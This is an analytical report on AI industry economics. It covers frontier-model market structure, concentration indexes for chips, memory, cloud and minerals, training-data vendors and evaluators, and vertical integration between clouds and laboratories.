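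A larger market can offset higher training costs. If the number of customers doubles, each laboratory's profit also doubles, and the market can still support three laboratories at a training cost of $600. The number of laboratories therefore depends on whether training costs grow faster or slower than sales.

But training costs grow because firms choose to spend more to make better models. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton argued that in industries like this, market growth may never bring in more firms, because the leaders respond by spending more on quality, which raises the cost of keeping up.

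Many clouds can sell an open-weight model that only one firm trained. Customers then see a competitive market, even if only a handful of companies can afford to train the next model and those companies get little of the revenue.

### Few firms at the frontier, many behind it

Vipra and Korinek applied this reasoning to AI in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals. They argued that the market for frontier models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it more cheaply than several could. Training a model is expensive but answering one more question is cheap, so the average cost falls as the number of users grows. A laboratory that spends $1 billion on training must recover $10 from each customer if it has 100 million customers, but $200 from each if it has 5 million.

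Economies of scope add to this. The same model can plan a holiday and check computer code, so one firm can serve both markets for little more than the cost of serving one. Early leaders also get first pick of chips, data and experienced researchers, and newcomers have to pay extra to hire those researchers away.

Most of these barriers are lower for models behind the frontier. Smaller models need less computing power and can use older chips, and many more engineers know how to build them. Vipra and Korinek therefore expected a few firms to set the price of the best models while many others competed for the remaining demand.

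A year later, in their November 2024 revision, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4. Many observers thought the leading laboratories' prices barely covered the cost of running the models, which is close to Bertrand competition. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, so a newcomer could still catch up if it was willing to spend enough.

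Korinek and Vipra did not expect this to last. Spending on computing for frontier models had been growing about threefold a year, which was quickly reducing the number of firms that a market of a given size could support. They compared the situation with the early days of online platforms, when many firms lost money for years until most gave up and the survivors raised prices. Three AI start-ups, Inflection, Adept and Character.ai, had already handed most of their leading staff to larger companies in deals that resembled takeovers. But the market was also growing, and Korinek and Vipra said they could not tell whether it would grow faster than spending on computing.

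They also described an intelligence feedback loop, in which a laboratory with the best internal model can use it to write code and do research, which helps it build the next model sooner than its competitors. If progress doesn't get harder too quickly, the leader pulls further ahead with each generation. Ordinary economies of scale only lower a leader's costs, but this loop would also improve its product, so it could turn a small lead into a lasting monopoly.

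In late 2026 the market has few sellers at the frontier and many behind it, which fits the 2023 forecast better than the 2024 snapshot. The forecast of a single dominant firm has not come true, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep overtaking one another.

### Gahntz's four futures

In December 2026, Gahntz, a senior fellow at Mozilla, set out four scenarios for the market in *Who Wins AI?* Each scenario combines an answer to how interchangeable models will become with an answer to how much capital it will take to build a competitive one.

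| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who gains most, besides compute and chip providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Application developers and firms that control distribution |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure, with an opening for application developers |
| Specialized Frontiers | Not in specialist fields | Low | Firms with their own data and knowledge of an industry |
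| Big AI | No | High | Frontier laboratories and the largest technology companies |

In Generic AI, models are like medicines whose patents have expired. Many companies can make them, so the price falls towards cost and the profit moves downstream to the companies with the best product or the most customers. A firm like Cursor could choose its base model almost entirely on price.

In Brent Crude AI, named after a grade of oil, buyers don't care whose tokens they get, but producing tokens takes so much capital that only enormous companies try. As in the earlier sunk-cost example, if competition keeps prices near running costs, it is unclear who would pay for the next model. The companies most likely to survive are those that make their money elsewhere, such as cloud providers that use a good model to sell more computing. Funcas' *The AI Gold Rush* (2026) similarly predicts several winners,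 as in cloud computing, and no place for firms that cannot sustain massive investment.

In Specialized Frontiers, general-purpose models are interchangeable, but leads in particular fields last. A company with decades of records from its own factories might have the best model for running factories, and a rival could not buy those records. Gahntz considers this the best case for Europe because of its industrial base.

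In Big AI, each generation of models needs more computing, more private data and more money than the last, and the extra spending keeps paying off. Gahntz thinks that only this one of the four would justify the very high valuations of frontier laboratories.

In late 2026, an insurer using AI to summarise letters already buys in a market close to the Generic AI scenario, while a design firm with hard projects buys in one close to Big AI. The scenarios probably describe kinds of work better than they describe the whole market, and a task can move from one scenario to another as open models catch up.

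### Do chip and compute providers always win?

Gahntz also claims that "compute and chip providers always win", whichever scenario comes true. There is good evidence that they have won so far. Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, put Nvidia's gross margin above 70 percent, meaning that it spent less than 30 cents of each dollar of sales on making the product. Funcas adds that infrastructure companies earn revenue regardless of which model wins.

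However, both of Gahntz's questions are about models, not about whether chips might become interchangeable too. The claim therefore holds across all four scenarios partly because the chip layer stays the same in each. In the worked example, a chip seller with no rivals wins in both cases, earning $800 if it faces a model monopoly and $1,600 if models are a commodity. With many sellers in both layers, a chip seller earns nothing. If the chips from Google, Amazon and the laboratories become good substitutes for Nvidia's, Generic AI would mostly benefit customers.

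The claim is weaker for clouds than for chip designers. According to SemiAnalysis, operating margins at Amazon's cloud business rose by about two percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, while Microsoft's drifted down and Oracle and CoreWeave reported lower cloud profits than investors had expected. All four companies were renting out computing in a boom, but Amazon did better partly because it also resells other companies' models, mainly Anthropic's, and Anthropic's sales were growing unexpectedly fast.

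Amazon also gains from Anthropic as an investor. It had invested $8 billion in the company and by February 2026 valued its stake at $60.6 billion. Grogan points out that Anthropic spends much of what it raises on Amazon's chips and cloud. A supplier that owns part of its customer loses less when profit shifts from computing to models. But Grogan also notes that the valuation rests on Amazon's internal assumptions, so the gain is less certain than revenue.

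Profit can also move between parts of the hardware layer. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that memory made up 63 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 percent in early 2024. Memory makers became a bottleneck while most attention was on processors. *The finances of AI* also projects that by the third quarter of 2026, five of the largest buyers of data-centre equipment, including Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, would be spending more on it than their operations bring in. Whether those companies profit from this spending depends on what the equipment earns over its lifetime, which can't be judged from their current revenue.

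Customers may also stop needing cloud companies for easy work. Tse and Jiang, in *The New Landscape of AI Compute*, expect the training of frontier models to stay concentrated while the running of models spreads across clouds, local sites and personal devices. Chipmakers would still sell the chips in those devices, but cloud companies would not be paid for the computing done on them.

So the claim is strongest for whoever controls the scarcest hardware at a given time. That has been Nvidia for most of the boom and memory makers for part of it.

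### The case for the laboratories

SemiAnalysis, whose customers include investors, argues in *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) that the profit has already moved to the laboratories. It says infrastructure companies took nearly all the profit from 2023 to 2025, but that this changed once AI agents began to do useful work on their own. It estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $44 billion in the first months of 2026. Over the same period, Anthropic's gross margin on running models rose from 38 percent to over 70 percent.

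The margin rose even though Anthropic had cut the price of its Opus models by two-thirds in November 2025. Newer chips and better software lowered the cost of producing a token by more than the price fell, and many customers switched from the cheaper Sonnet models to Opus.

Nishball and colleagues give two reasons why competition won't take this profit away. First, customers doing demanding work will not accept a slightly worse model, so cheap open-weight models put little pressure on the price of the best ones. Second, no laboratory has enough chips to serve the whole market, so none gains much by undercutting the others. As in the earlier example of milder competition, full data centres keep prices up, and this effect would weaken if chips became plentiful.

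Their statement that laboratories are capturing "all the value" is stronger than their own figures support. They also report that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year and that the price of renting an Nvidia H100 chip on a one-year contract was up 40 percent from its October 2025 low, so money was reaching several layers at once.

Part of the laboratories' gain came from suppliers that chose not to charge more. Nishball and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's newest system costs buyers $38.10 per watt of capacity, compared with $37.40 for the previous one, even though it does more than twice as much work per watt. They think Nvidia and TSMC have misjudged the market. If demand in the worked example rose so that the first customer would pay $140 instead of $100, the chip seller's most profitable price would rise from $60 to $80. A supplier that keeps charging $60 leaves money with its customers,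 but it can raise its price later.

Dylan Patel makes a stronger version of the argument in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), an August interview. A megawatt of computing costs roughly $10 million to $15 million, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. A company that earns more from each chip can pay more for it, so Patel expects Anthropic and OpenAI to outbid everyone else. They were already taking about a third of new capacity in 2026. Epoch AI agrees that their share may grow substantially within a few years, though most of the world's AI computing still goes to others.

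However, if laboratories bid against each other for scarce chips, the price of computing rises and some of their profit goes back to their suppliers.

Anthropic's accounts show how expensive it is to stay ahead. The company made its first profit in the second quarter of 2026, according to Patel. In the third quarter its revenue reached $17 billion, but growth slowed and it returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Epoch AI estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) describes the business as thriving, but with a "$441 billion asterisk" because its commitments were also growing rapidly.

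A laboratory can have a gross margin above 70 percent and still run an operating loss. Gross margin accounts for the cost of running existing models, while the operating result also includes the cost of research and training new ones. A laboratory can therefore make a lot of money on each answer and pay most of it to chip and cloud companies to develop its next model.

Whether the laboratories keep their profits therefore depends on whether a lead earns more before others catch up than the next lead costs. Suppose that a new model brings in $2 billion a month above its running costs while it is ahead, and very little afterwards. A three-month lead then earns $6 billion, which pays for a successor that costs $5 billion. A successor that costs $8 billion would require a lead of at least four months. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, so its leads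 will have to last longer or earn much more each month to keep up.

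## Which firms and countries control the supply layers?

A few firms control the hardware that AI developers need. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and TSMC makes nearly all of them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply their fast memory, and ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Further upstream, China refines most of the world's supply of several minerals. Amazon, Microsoft and Google take nearly two-thirds of cloud revenue. Many more firms sell models, but customers spend their money with far fewer of them than the number of models suggests.

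### One scale for the whole stack

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured market concentration in most layers of the stack on a single scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). The values date from July 2026, though many of the underlying market shares are for 2025. US agencies call a market with an HHI above 1,800 highly concentrated.

| Layer | Leading firms or country | Share | HHI | Counted by |
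|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage (OpenRouter) | About a dozen providers | 19% (largest) | 1,149 | Firm |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 63% (all three) | 1,410 | Firm |
| Chip-design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | 74% (all three) | 2,030 | Firm |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 57% (largest) | 4,174 | Firm |
| AI accelerators | Nvidia | 86% | Not calculated | Firm |
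| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 | Firm |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML | 100% | 10,000 | Firm |
| Cobalt refining | China | 79% | 6,241 | Country |
| Rare-earth processing | China | 90% | 8,100 | Country |
| Graphite processing | China | 93% | 8,649 | Country |
| Gallium production | China | 99% | 9,804 | Country |

Akimitsu adds up the squared shares of the sellers that a source names and leaves out the small ones that the source groups together, so the values are lower bounds. Several values use only one share. The packaging index of 8,100 is TSMC's 90 percent squared, and the cobalt, rare-earth and graphite values are China's share squared. The memory index of 4,174 is more informative because it combines shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent.

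Electricity has no index because the difficulty is slow grid connection rather than a dominant seller. A new US power plant typically waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid, up from under two years in 2008. Data centres used 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023, and Akimitsu cites projections of 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. Grid operators and permitting offices therefore influence who can build a data centre, although they don't sell to AI developers in the usual sense.

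### Nvidia and the chips that compete with it

Akimitsu's 86 percent for Nvidia's share of accelerators (GPUs and other AI chips) is an analysts' estimate. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about three-fifths in November. The two figures probably measure different things. An estimate of chip sales misses most of the processors that Google designs for its own data centres, while an estimate of computing power includes them. A share of 86 percent contributes 7,396 to an HHI, while a share of 60 percent contributes 3,600, which is still twice the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

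*Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that Nvidia's data-centre business sold $107.6 billion of equipment in its latest reported quarter. The largest cloud companies, which are also designing chips to replace Nvidia's, bought $60.1 billion of that. Smaller cloud companies and AI laboratories bought the other $47.5 billion.

Many of those smaller customers rely on Nvidia for credit as well as chips. Sonnenfeld and Henriques (2026) report in *Chipping away at the myth of the indispensable company* that Nvidia's equity stakes in other companies grew from about $7 billion to $99 billion. Nvidia also conditionally guaranteed up to $105 billion in leases for an OpenAI campus in Ohio. In late August 2026 it paused some of its credit guarantees for cloud operators. The smaller buyers' share of its data-centre sales then slipped from 45.3 to 44.1 percent,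 a change too small to prove much. But a chip seller that decides which cloud operators can borrow has more influence than its market share implies.

Nvidia's strongest competition comes from Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google develops with the chip company Broadcom. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the second. Their combined computing power grew faster, doubling to the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100s, because the newer chips are more powerful. Google already had more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs, according to Epoch AI.

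Google now also sells TPUs to its competitors. In late October 2026, OpenAI said it planned to buy them, and Oracle became the first major cloud outside Google to offer them. Parekh (2026) adds in *AI: Google's TPU Moment* that Anthropic's IPO filing tied roughly $400 billion of its computing commitments to TPUs. Broadcom has also started shipping OpenAI's first custom chip. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom's chief executive says Google's newest TPU matches or beats Nvidia's Vera Rubin, but he is not a neutral judge because Broadcom helps make the TPU.

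Amazon's Trainium is another alternative, and Huawei sells accelerators in China. In *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully*, Morgan (2026) writes that AMD, the other large American GPU designer, may not be gaining on Nvidia at all in AI systems. Nvidia is losing share mostly to companies that are, or were, its largest customers.

These shares could change quickly. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, roughly half of the stock is always less than seven months old, so a few quarters of strong TPU sales would noticeably reduce Nvidia's share of the total.

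### The suppliers that every chip designer shares

A developer that replaces Nvidia's chips with Google's still depends on TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) describes Google's Ironwood TPU as two TSMC-made processor dies with 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia's chips also depend on TSMC and the same kind of memory. More competition among chip designers therefore does not change the concentration in manufacturing and memory. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that a single Taiwanese company still makes almost all AI chips.

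TSMC makes the processors and then mounts them beside stacks of memory, a step called advanced packaging. Packaging was one of the tightest bottlenecks of the early AI boom. Epoch AI, drawing on trade sources, puts TSMC's packaging capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. This roughly fivefold expansion greatly helps buyers waiting for chips, but it would not change the HHI because TSMC owns the new lines.

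Printing has more slack. Phones, PCs and networking equipment also use the most advanced processors, and Epoch AI estimates that the four main designers of AI chips used only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. TSMC could move some production from phones to AI if AI customers paid enough, and it has a growing reason to do so. Morgan (2026) reports in *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* that AI chips bring in around a third of the company's revenue.

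Memory has no such reserve because almost all high-bandwidth memory already goes into AI chips. All three makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the ASML machines to equip them.

ASML scores 10,000 because the market is defined as extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML makes. Canon and Nikon sell older types of lithography machines, so a market that included those would score lower. The narrow definition is the right one for AI because the older machines can't economically print the most advanced chips. Akimitsu applies the same reasoning to packaging and memory, since each is a single step that a chipmaker can't skip.

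### Who owns the computing power

The cloud index of 1,410 is based on Synergy Research Group's revenue figures for 2025. Shares of about 29 percent for Amazon, 20 for Microsoft and 13 for Google account for nearly all of the index. But cloud revenue includes websites, databases and storage, and Akimitsu treats it only as a stand-in for computing capacity.

Ranking companies by the AI chips they own gives a different order from ranking them by cloud revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google is third in cloud revenue but owns the most AI computing power. Meta hardly appears in the cloud figures because it uses its chips mainly for its own products. Revenue shares better reflect the choice facing a start-up that wants to rent computing power.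 Ownership is more useful for judging who could train the next frontier model, though it leaves out laboratories that have rented most of another company's data centre for years ahead.

### Minerals and the cost of a missing part

For minerals, Akimitsu counts countries instead of firms, and finds that processing is more concentrated than reserves. China has 32 percent of the world's graphite reserves but does 93 percent of the processing. The gap is larger for cobalt, where China has 1.3 percent of reserves but does 79 percent of the refining. Most cobalt ore is in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

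Refiners recover gallium as a by-product of making alumina, the raw material for aluminium, rather than from dedicated mines. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina but extract almost none of the gallium in it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. Akimitsu concludes that China's position comes from the plants it built, so other countries could build similar ones.

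China can withhold supplies of gallium. It began requiring export licences for the metal in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply.

A higher price by itself hardly hurts a chipmaker. Let $C$ be the cost of making one unit of a product, $p_i$ the price of one of its inputs, and $\theta_i$ the share of the product's cost that the input accounts for. Then

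$$\frac{\partial \ln C}{\partial \ln p_i} = \theta_i$$

A 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the cost of the product by $\theta_i$ percent. Suppose a component costs $1,000 to make and contains $1 of gallium, so $\theta_i$ is 0.001. If gallium becomes ten times as expensive, the component costs $1,009, less than 1 percent more. But if the gallium stops arriving, the manufacturer can't make the component and loses the entire sale. Akimitsu therefore considers losing the supply much more dangerous than a price rise.

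Memory is different because a memory maker can hurt its customers just by raising prices. Epoch AI estimates that memory makes up 63 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components, so a 10 percent rise in memory prices adds about 6 percent to the total component cost.

The cost-share result also suggests that stockpiling is a particularly good defence for gallium. A manufacturer that uses $1 of gallium per component can stockpile a year's supply for $1 per component it plans to make that year. A year's stock of high-bandwidth memory would be ruinously expensive, and much of it would be obsolete before anyone used it. Gallium's near-maximum HHI therefore probably exaggerates the threat to AI, especially since gallium goes mainly into power and optical components rather than the silicon processor itself. Akimitsu considers tungsten and rare-earth processing harder cases. For example, magnets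 without rare earths have roughly a tenth of the strength of the best ones, and new refineries take years to build.

### Twenty developers in two countries

Akimitsu also used Epoch AI's database to count who releases frontier models. The HHI by developer was about 490 in 2025, equivalent to roughly 20 firms of equal size. The HHI by country was about 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to fewer than two countries of equal size.

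Model releases can be spread across many firms and still be concentrated in a few countries. Suppose ten Chinese and ten American laboratories each released 5 percent of the models. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares, would be 20 × 5² = 500 by firm. Each country would have half of the releases, so the index by country would be 2 × 50² = 5,000. A customer who disliked one laboratory's terms would have 19 others to try, but only two governments would make the laws that the laboratories have to follow.

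The index value above 5,000 is shaky because it covers only 23 models released by July 2026. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 frontier models and American ones 68, for an index of about 4,100, still well above the 2,977 of 2023. Counting releases also gives a minor update from a small laboratory the same weight as GPT-6.

The switch from counting firms to counting countries affects Akimitsu's main finding, that concentration rises steadily upstream. By firm, the rise from models to memory, packaging and lithography is steep and hard to dispute. Minerals may be less concentrated by firm than by country, because several companies may share China's refining of a mineral. Counting every layer by country makes the rise less steep. Combining the three big American clouds would put the cloud layer's concentration at 3,969 or more, and combining the two South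 Korean memory makers would bring memory to about 6,600. Countries are the right unit for assessing the threat of an export ban, because a government can impose one on all its firms at once. The number of competing firms matters more for prices.

### Tokens, dollars and downloads

The usage figures come from a single marketplace, OpenRouter. In July 2026 its largest provider had 19 percent of the tokens and no other reached 16 percent. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of activity and American developers for 33 percent.

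By November, the layer that had been the least concentrated in the table in July was close to the 1,800 line. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026) reports that two DeepSeek models accounted for 80.4 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens in the week to November 22. DeepSeek's 38 percent share alone adds 1,466 points to the index, more than the July total for all developers. The Z.ai and Tencent models that came next bring the index to about 1,520. The other half of the tokens could push it past 1,800, depending on how many developers share them.

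Tokens are also an odd unit of market share because an agent rereads its instructions, files and earlier results at every step. The average agent request on OpenRouter in October carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that in November agents made 21 percent of the requests, used 79 percent of the tokens and accounted for 54 percent of the spending. Much of the rereading is very cheap because suppliers store recent text and charge little to process it again. Token counts therefore favour whichever model runs the longest loops at the lowest price. In the same month, open-weight models reached 78 percent of tokens, while closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of the spending.

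No public source divides that money among all the developers, but two hypothetical splits give a rough range. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had 24 percent of spending, 72 percent in total, they would contribute 1,728 to the index, close to the 1,800 threshold before counting anyone else. If one of them had 48 percent and the other two had 12 percent each, they would contribute 2,592. Measured by spending, the model layer is probably at or above the threshold.

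OpenRouter is small, too. It handled 182 trillion tokens in the week of November 9, when agents paid an average of $0.12 per million and people $0.41, so total spending that week was roughly $20 million to $75 million. Todd's figure of $100 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic comes to about $1.9 billion a week. OpenRouter's customers spent at most about 4 percent of that. According to Yicai Global, the platform leaves out developers' own APIs, the big clouds, models that companies run themselves, and consumer apps. Its figures therefore exclude ChatGPT subscriptions, for instance.

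Revenue is also an imperfect measure of market share. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined sales mix subscriptions with API fees, Google earns money from Gemini partly through search and office software, and a developer that gives its model away may earn nothing from it even if thousands of firms use it. The 66 percent Chinese share is good evidence that developers who shop around are running Chinese models, but it doesn't show that Chinese companies have two-thirds of the AI market. Yicai Global notes that these companies have trouble turning the traffic into income.

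*Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (Thomas, 2026) examines revenue, tokens, downloads and web traffic as measures for antitrust cases, and finds that comparable data covering the whole market are difficult to get. Downloads exclude closed models entirely, and one download may serve a single hobbyist or a million customers. Web traffic counts people using chatbots but misses software calling an API. Thomas argues that where shares can't be measured properly, competition authorities should stop treating market definition, market shares and market power as separate steps, and examine directly how firms compete. That would require new evidence, particularly surveys of what customers would switch to.

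### When a high share gives little power

An HHI doesn't measure market power. A firm with a 90 percent share may have no power over price if competitors could easily enter the market, or if its customers are large enough to bargain. It may also have won its share by offering a better or cheaper product. Akimitsu acknowledges all of this, citing the economist Carl Shapiro.

In late 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30 percent on its whole fleet of Nvidia chips before using any Google TPUs. OpenAI got better terms because it could credibly buy from Google instead. Market shares would have shown no change at that point, since OpenAI was still using Nvidia's chips.

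Memory makers, in contrast, raised prices sixfold in a year, although their market has a much lower HHI than the one in which Nvidia holds 86 percent. When all three suppliers have sold out, a customer who rejects one maker's price can't buy more memory from the other two, so even the smallest can charge a great deal. In a shortage, the number of sellers matters less than whether any of them has supply left. New factories could end this pricing power without changing any maker's market share.

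Aoki (2026), an economist at Japan's competition authority, proposes a broader set of measures in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*: market power, entry and growth, innovation, changes in rank, switching, and access to essential inputs, with weights that vary by technology and over time. The list makes sense for AI, where OpenAI's discount would count under switching and the memory shortage under access to inputs. But the weights leave plenty of room for disagreement, whereas two people who calculate the HHI from the same data will get the same answer.

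### Sellers of data and practice

Akimitsu's index leaves out several smaller layers, including the companies that sell human expertise to AI laboratories. Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor recruit people, from casual workers to doctors and lawyers, to write model answers, rank a model's responses, or draw up the marking schemes used in training. These companies are private and seldom publish accounts, so any estimate of their market shares is rough. Surge reportedly earned more than $1 billion in 2024 without outside investors, compared with $870 million at Scale. Mercor was valued at $10 billion in October 2025.

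Training-data vendors sell mainly to a handful of large laboratories. Vendors can learn from orders what a laboratory's next model will be good at, for example when it suddenly wants thousands of tax problems. They therefore need their customers to trust them to keep this information confidential.

Scale lost much of that trust in June 2025, when Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the company and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, was planning to leave. Google had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year. OpenAI was also winding down its work with Scale, though it had begun before the deal. In July Scale laid off 200 employees, about 14 percent of its staff. By August, according to TechCrunch, Meta's own researchers were using Surge and Mercor as well.

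Anthropic and OpenAI are committing more money to Google's chips, even though Google competes with them at least as directly as Meta does. Customers leave a supplier because of its owner when they have alternatives. A laboratory leaving Scale could hire similar experts, often the same people, through another vendor, but a laboratory that refuses to buy from Google has few other places to find that much computing power.

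A newer business is selling practice environments, which are simulated workplaces where an agent attempts tasks and software scores the results. An environment might be a copy of an online shop or a code repository with a bug to fix. Surge and Mercor sell them, as do specialists such as Mechanize. Prime Intellect runs a public hub where developers share them. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Laboratories can also build their own, as Cursor did for Composer, which limits what vendors can charge.

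### Hosting sites and evaluators

Most open-weight models reach the public through Hugging Face, a website that stores models and datasets for anyone to download. Several rival suppliers, including Google, Amazon, Nvidia, AMD and Intel, own parts of it, and none controls it. Hugging Face can remove a model or make users accept terms first, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Developers can also post the same files elsewhere, for example on Alibaba's ModelScope, so Hugging Face would be fairly easy to replace despite its very high share of model hosting.

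Hosting models is competitive too. The number of companies serving models through OpenRouter rose from 78 to 131 in a year, and several often offer the same model. A host that imposed strict rules on an open-weight model would quickly lose customers to hosts that didn't.

Evaluation is a small market, but its results influence which models customers buy. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis publish comparisons, METR tests how well models carry out long tasks, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also runs tests. Evaluators often struggle to stay independent because laboratories have both the models and most of the money. OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems. Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark.

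A laboratory can also gain an advantage without paying the evaluator. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best score will look better than it is, even if every vote is honest. Smaller developers had fewer chances to do the same.

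## Will large firms buy or rebuild the layers they depend on?

Large firms are already moving into the layers next to their own, more often through investments, long contracts and in-house projects than full mergers. Cloud companies own stakes in the laboratories that rent their computers. Nvidia has invested in its customers and agreed to buy the main website for open-weight models. Laboratories are designing chips and buying software companies. Some ties have loosened, most importantly the one that gave Microsoft exclusive rights to OpenAI's models. A market of separate component makers will probably survive, but with fewer suppliers that have no stake in their customers' or rivals' businesses.

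### Why a firm buys its neighbour

The simplest motive for vertical integration is to stop paying a supplier's profit margin. In the earlier example of a chip monopolist and a model monopolist, a merger would lower the final price and still raise their combined profit.

A firm that needs enough of a part can get a similar saving by building its own. Suppose a laboratory pays $30,000 per chip, and could have its own version made for $15,000 after spending $1 billion on the design. It would break even after about 67,000 chips. OpenAI and Google buy enough chips to recover the design cost, but a start-up renting a few hundred would not.

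Firms also integrate to secure scarce supply. A contract helps, but damages for a late delivery don't replace the missing chips. A company that owns the factory or the data centre can meet its own needs first.

The third motive is to keep a part away from competitors, which economists call foreclosure. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* argues that the large technology companies have the means and the motivation to use their market power this way.

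### How foreclosure works

A firm that sells an input to its competitors can foreclose them by refusing to sell, raising the price, delivering late, or keeping the best version for itself. The competitors' products then become more expensive or fall behind, and some of their users switch to the supplier's product. The supplier loses sales of the input, so foreclosure is profitable only if it gains more from the new users than it loses.

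Suppose a cloud company earns $4 on the computing behind each sale that a rival laboratory makes. It earns $10 on each sale of its own model, including the computing. If it cuts the rival off completely, it gains when

$$\delta \times 10 > 4$$

where $\delta$ is the share of the rival's users who switch to the cloud company's model. It needs more than 40 percent of them.

The cloud company might instead own a quarter of a partner laboratory. Each user who moves to the partner brings the cloud company $4 for computing and a quarter of the partner's $6 profit, for a total of $5.50, so it would need 73 percent of the rival's users to move. A minority stake therefore gives the cloud company a weaker motive for foreclosure than full ownership would.

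If the rival can rent similar computing elsewhere, cutting it off fails, because the rival keeps its users and the cloud company loses a customer. But in a shortage, the cloud company can sell the refused capacity to another customer at the same price. It loses almost nothing by refusing, so even a small $\delta$ makes refusal worthwhile. Chips and memory are scarce in 2026, so foreclosure is a bigger worry for them than it would be if both were plentiful.

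Chicago school economists objected to this theory because a monopolist can already collect its profit through the price of the input. The chip seller in the earlier example made $1,600 from many competing model sellers, the same as it would have made by owning the only model, so it had no reason to drive any of them out. The objection is weaker when a customer might enter the supplier's own layer. Google's models, for instance, give it a large in-house use for its own chips, and it now sells those chips in competition with Nvidia.

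In June 2025, after press reports that OpenAI was buying the coding tool company Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with less than a week's notice. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing power. Windsurf's users could still connect their own Anthropic accounts, and Windsurf offered them Google's Gemini at a discount. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Anthropic restored access after another start-up, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July. The cut-off was an inconvenience, but Windsurf stayed in business, largely because it could sell a competing model.

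### Cloud companies and the laboratories they fund

The best account of the ties between cloud providers and AI laboratories is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by US Federal Trade Commission staff, who could demand internal documents. By January 2025, Microsoft had put $13.75 billion into OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion into Anthropic.

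In return for investing in AI laboratories, the cloud companies received equity and a share of certain revenues. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Some agreements gave a cloud company exclusive rights, consultation rights or advance notice of important decisions. The laboratories got discounted computing, and the cloud companies got access to some of the laboratories' technology, financial information and chip plans. The FTC's staff worried that the cloud companies, which also develop their own models, could use what they learned to build competing products.

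The agreements also required the laboratories to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud, an arrangement the FTC's staff call "circular spending". Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion and the laboratory must spend $800 million of it on the investor's computing services, which cost the investor $500 million to provide. The cloud company has put only $700 million at risk, reports $800 million of extra revenue, and still owns the shares. The laboratory has also written its software for that cloud, which makes switching to another provider harder.

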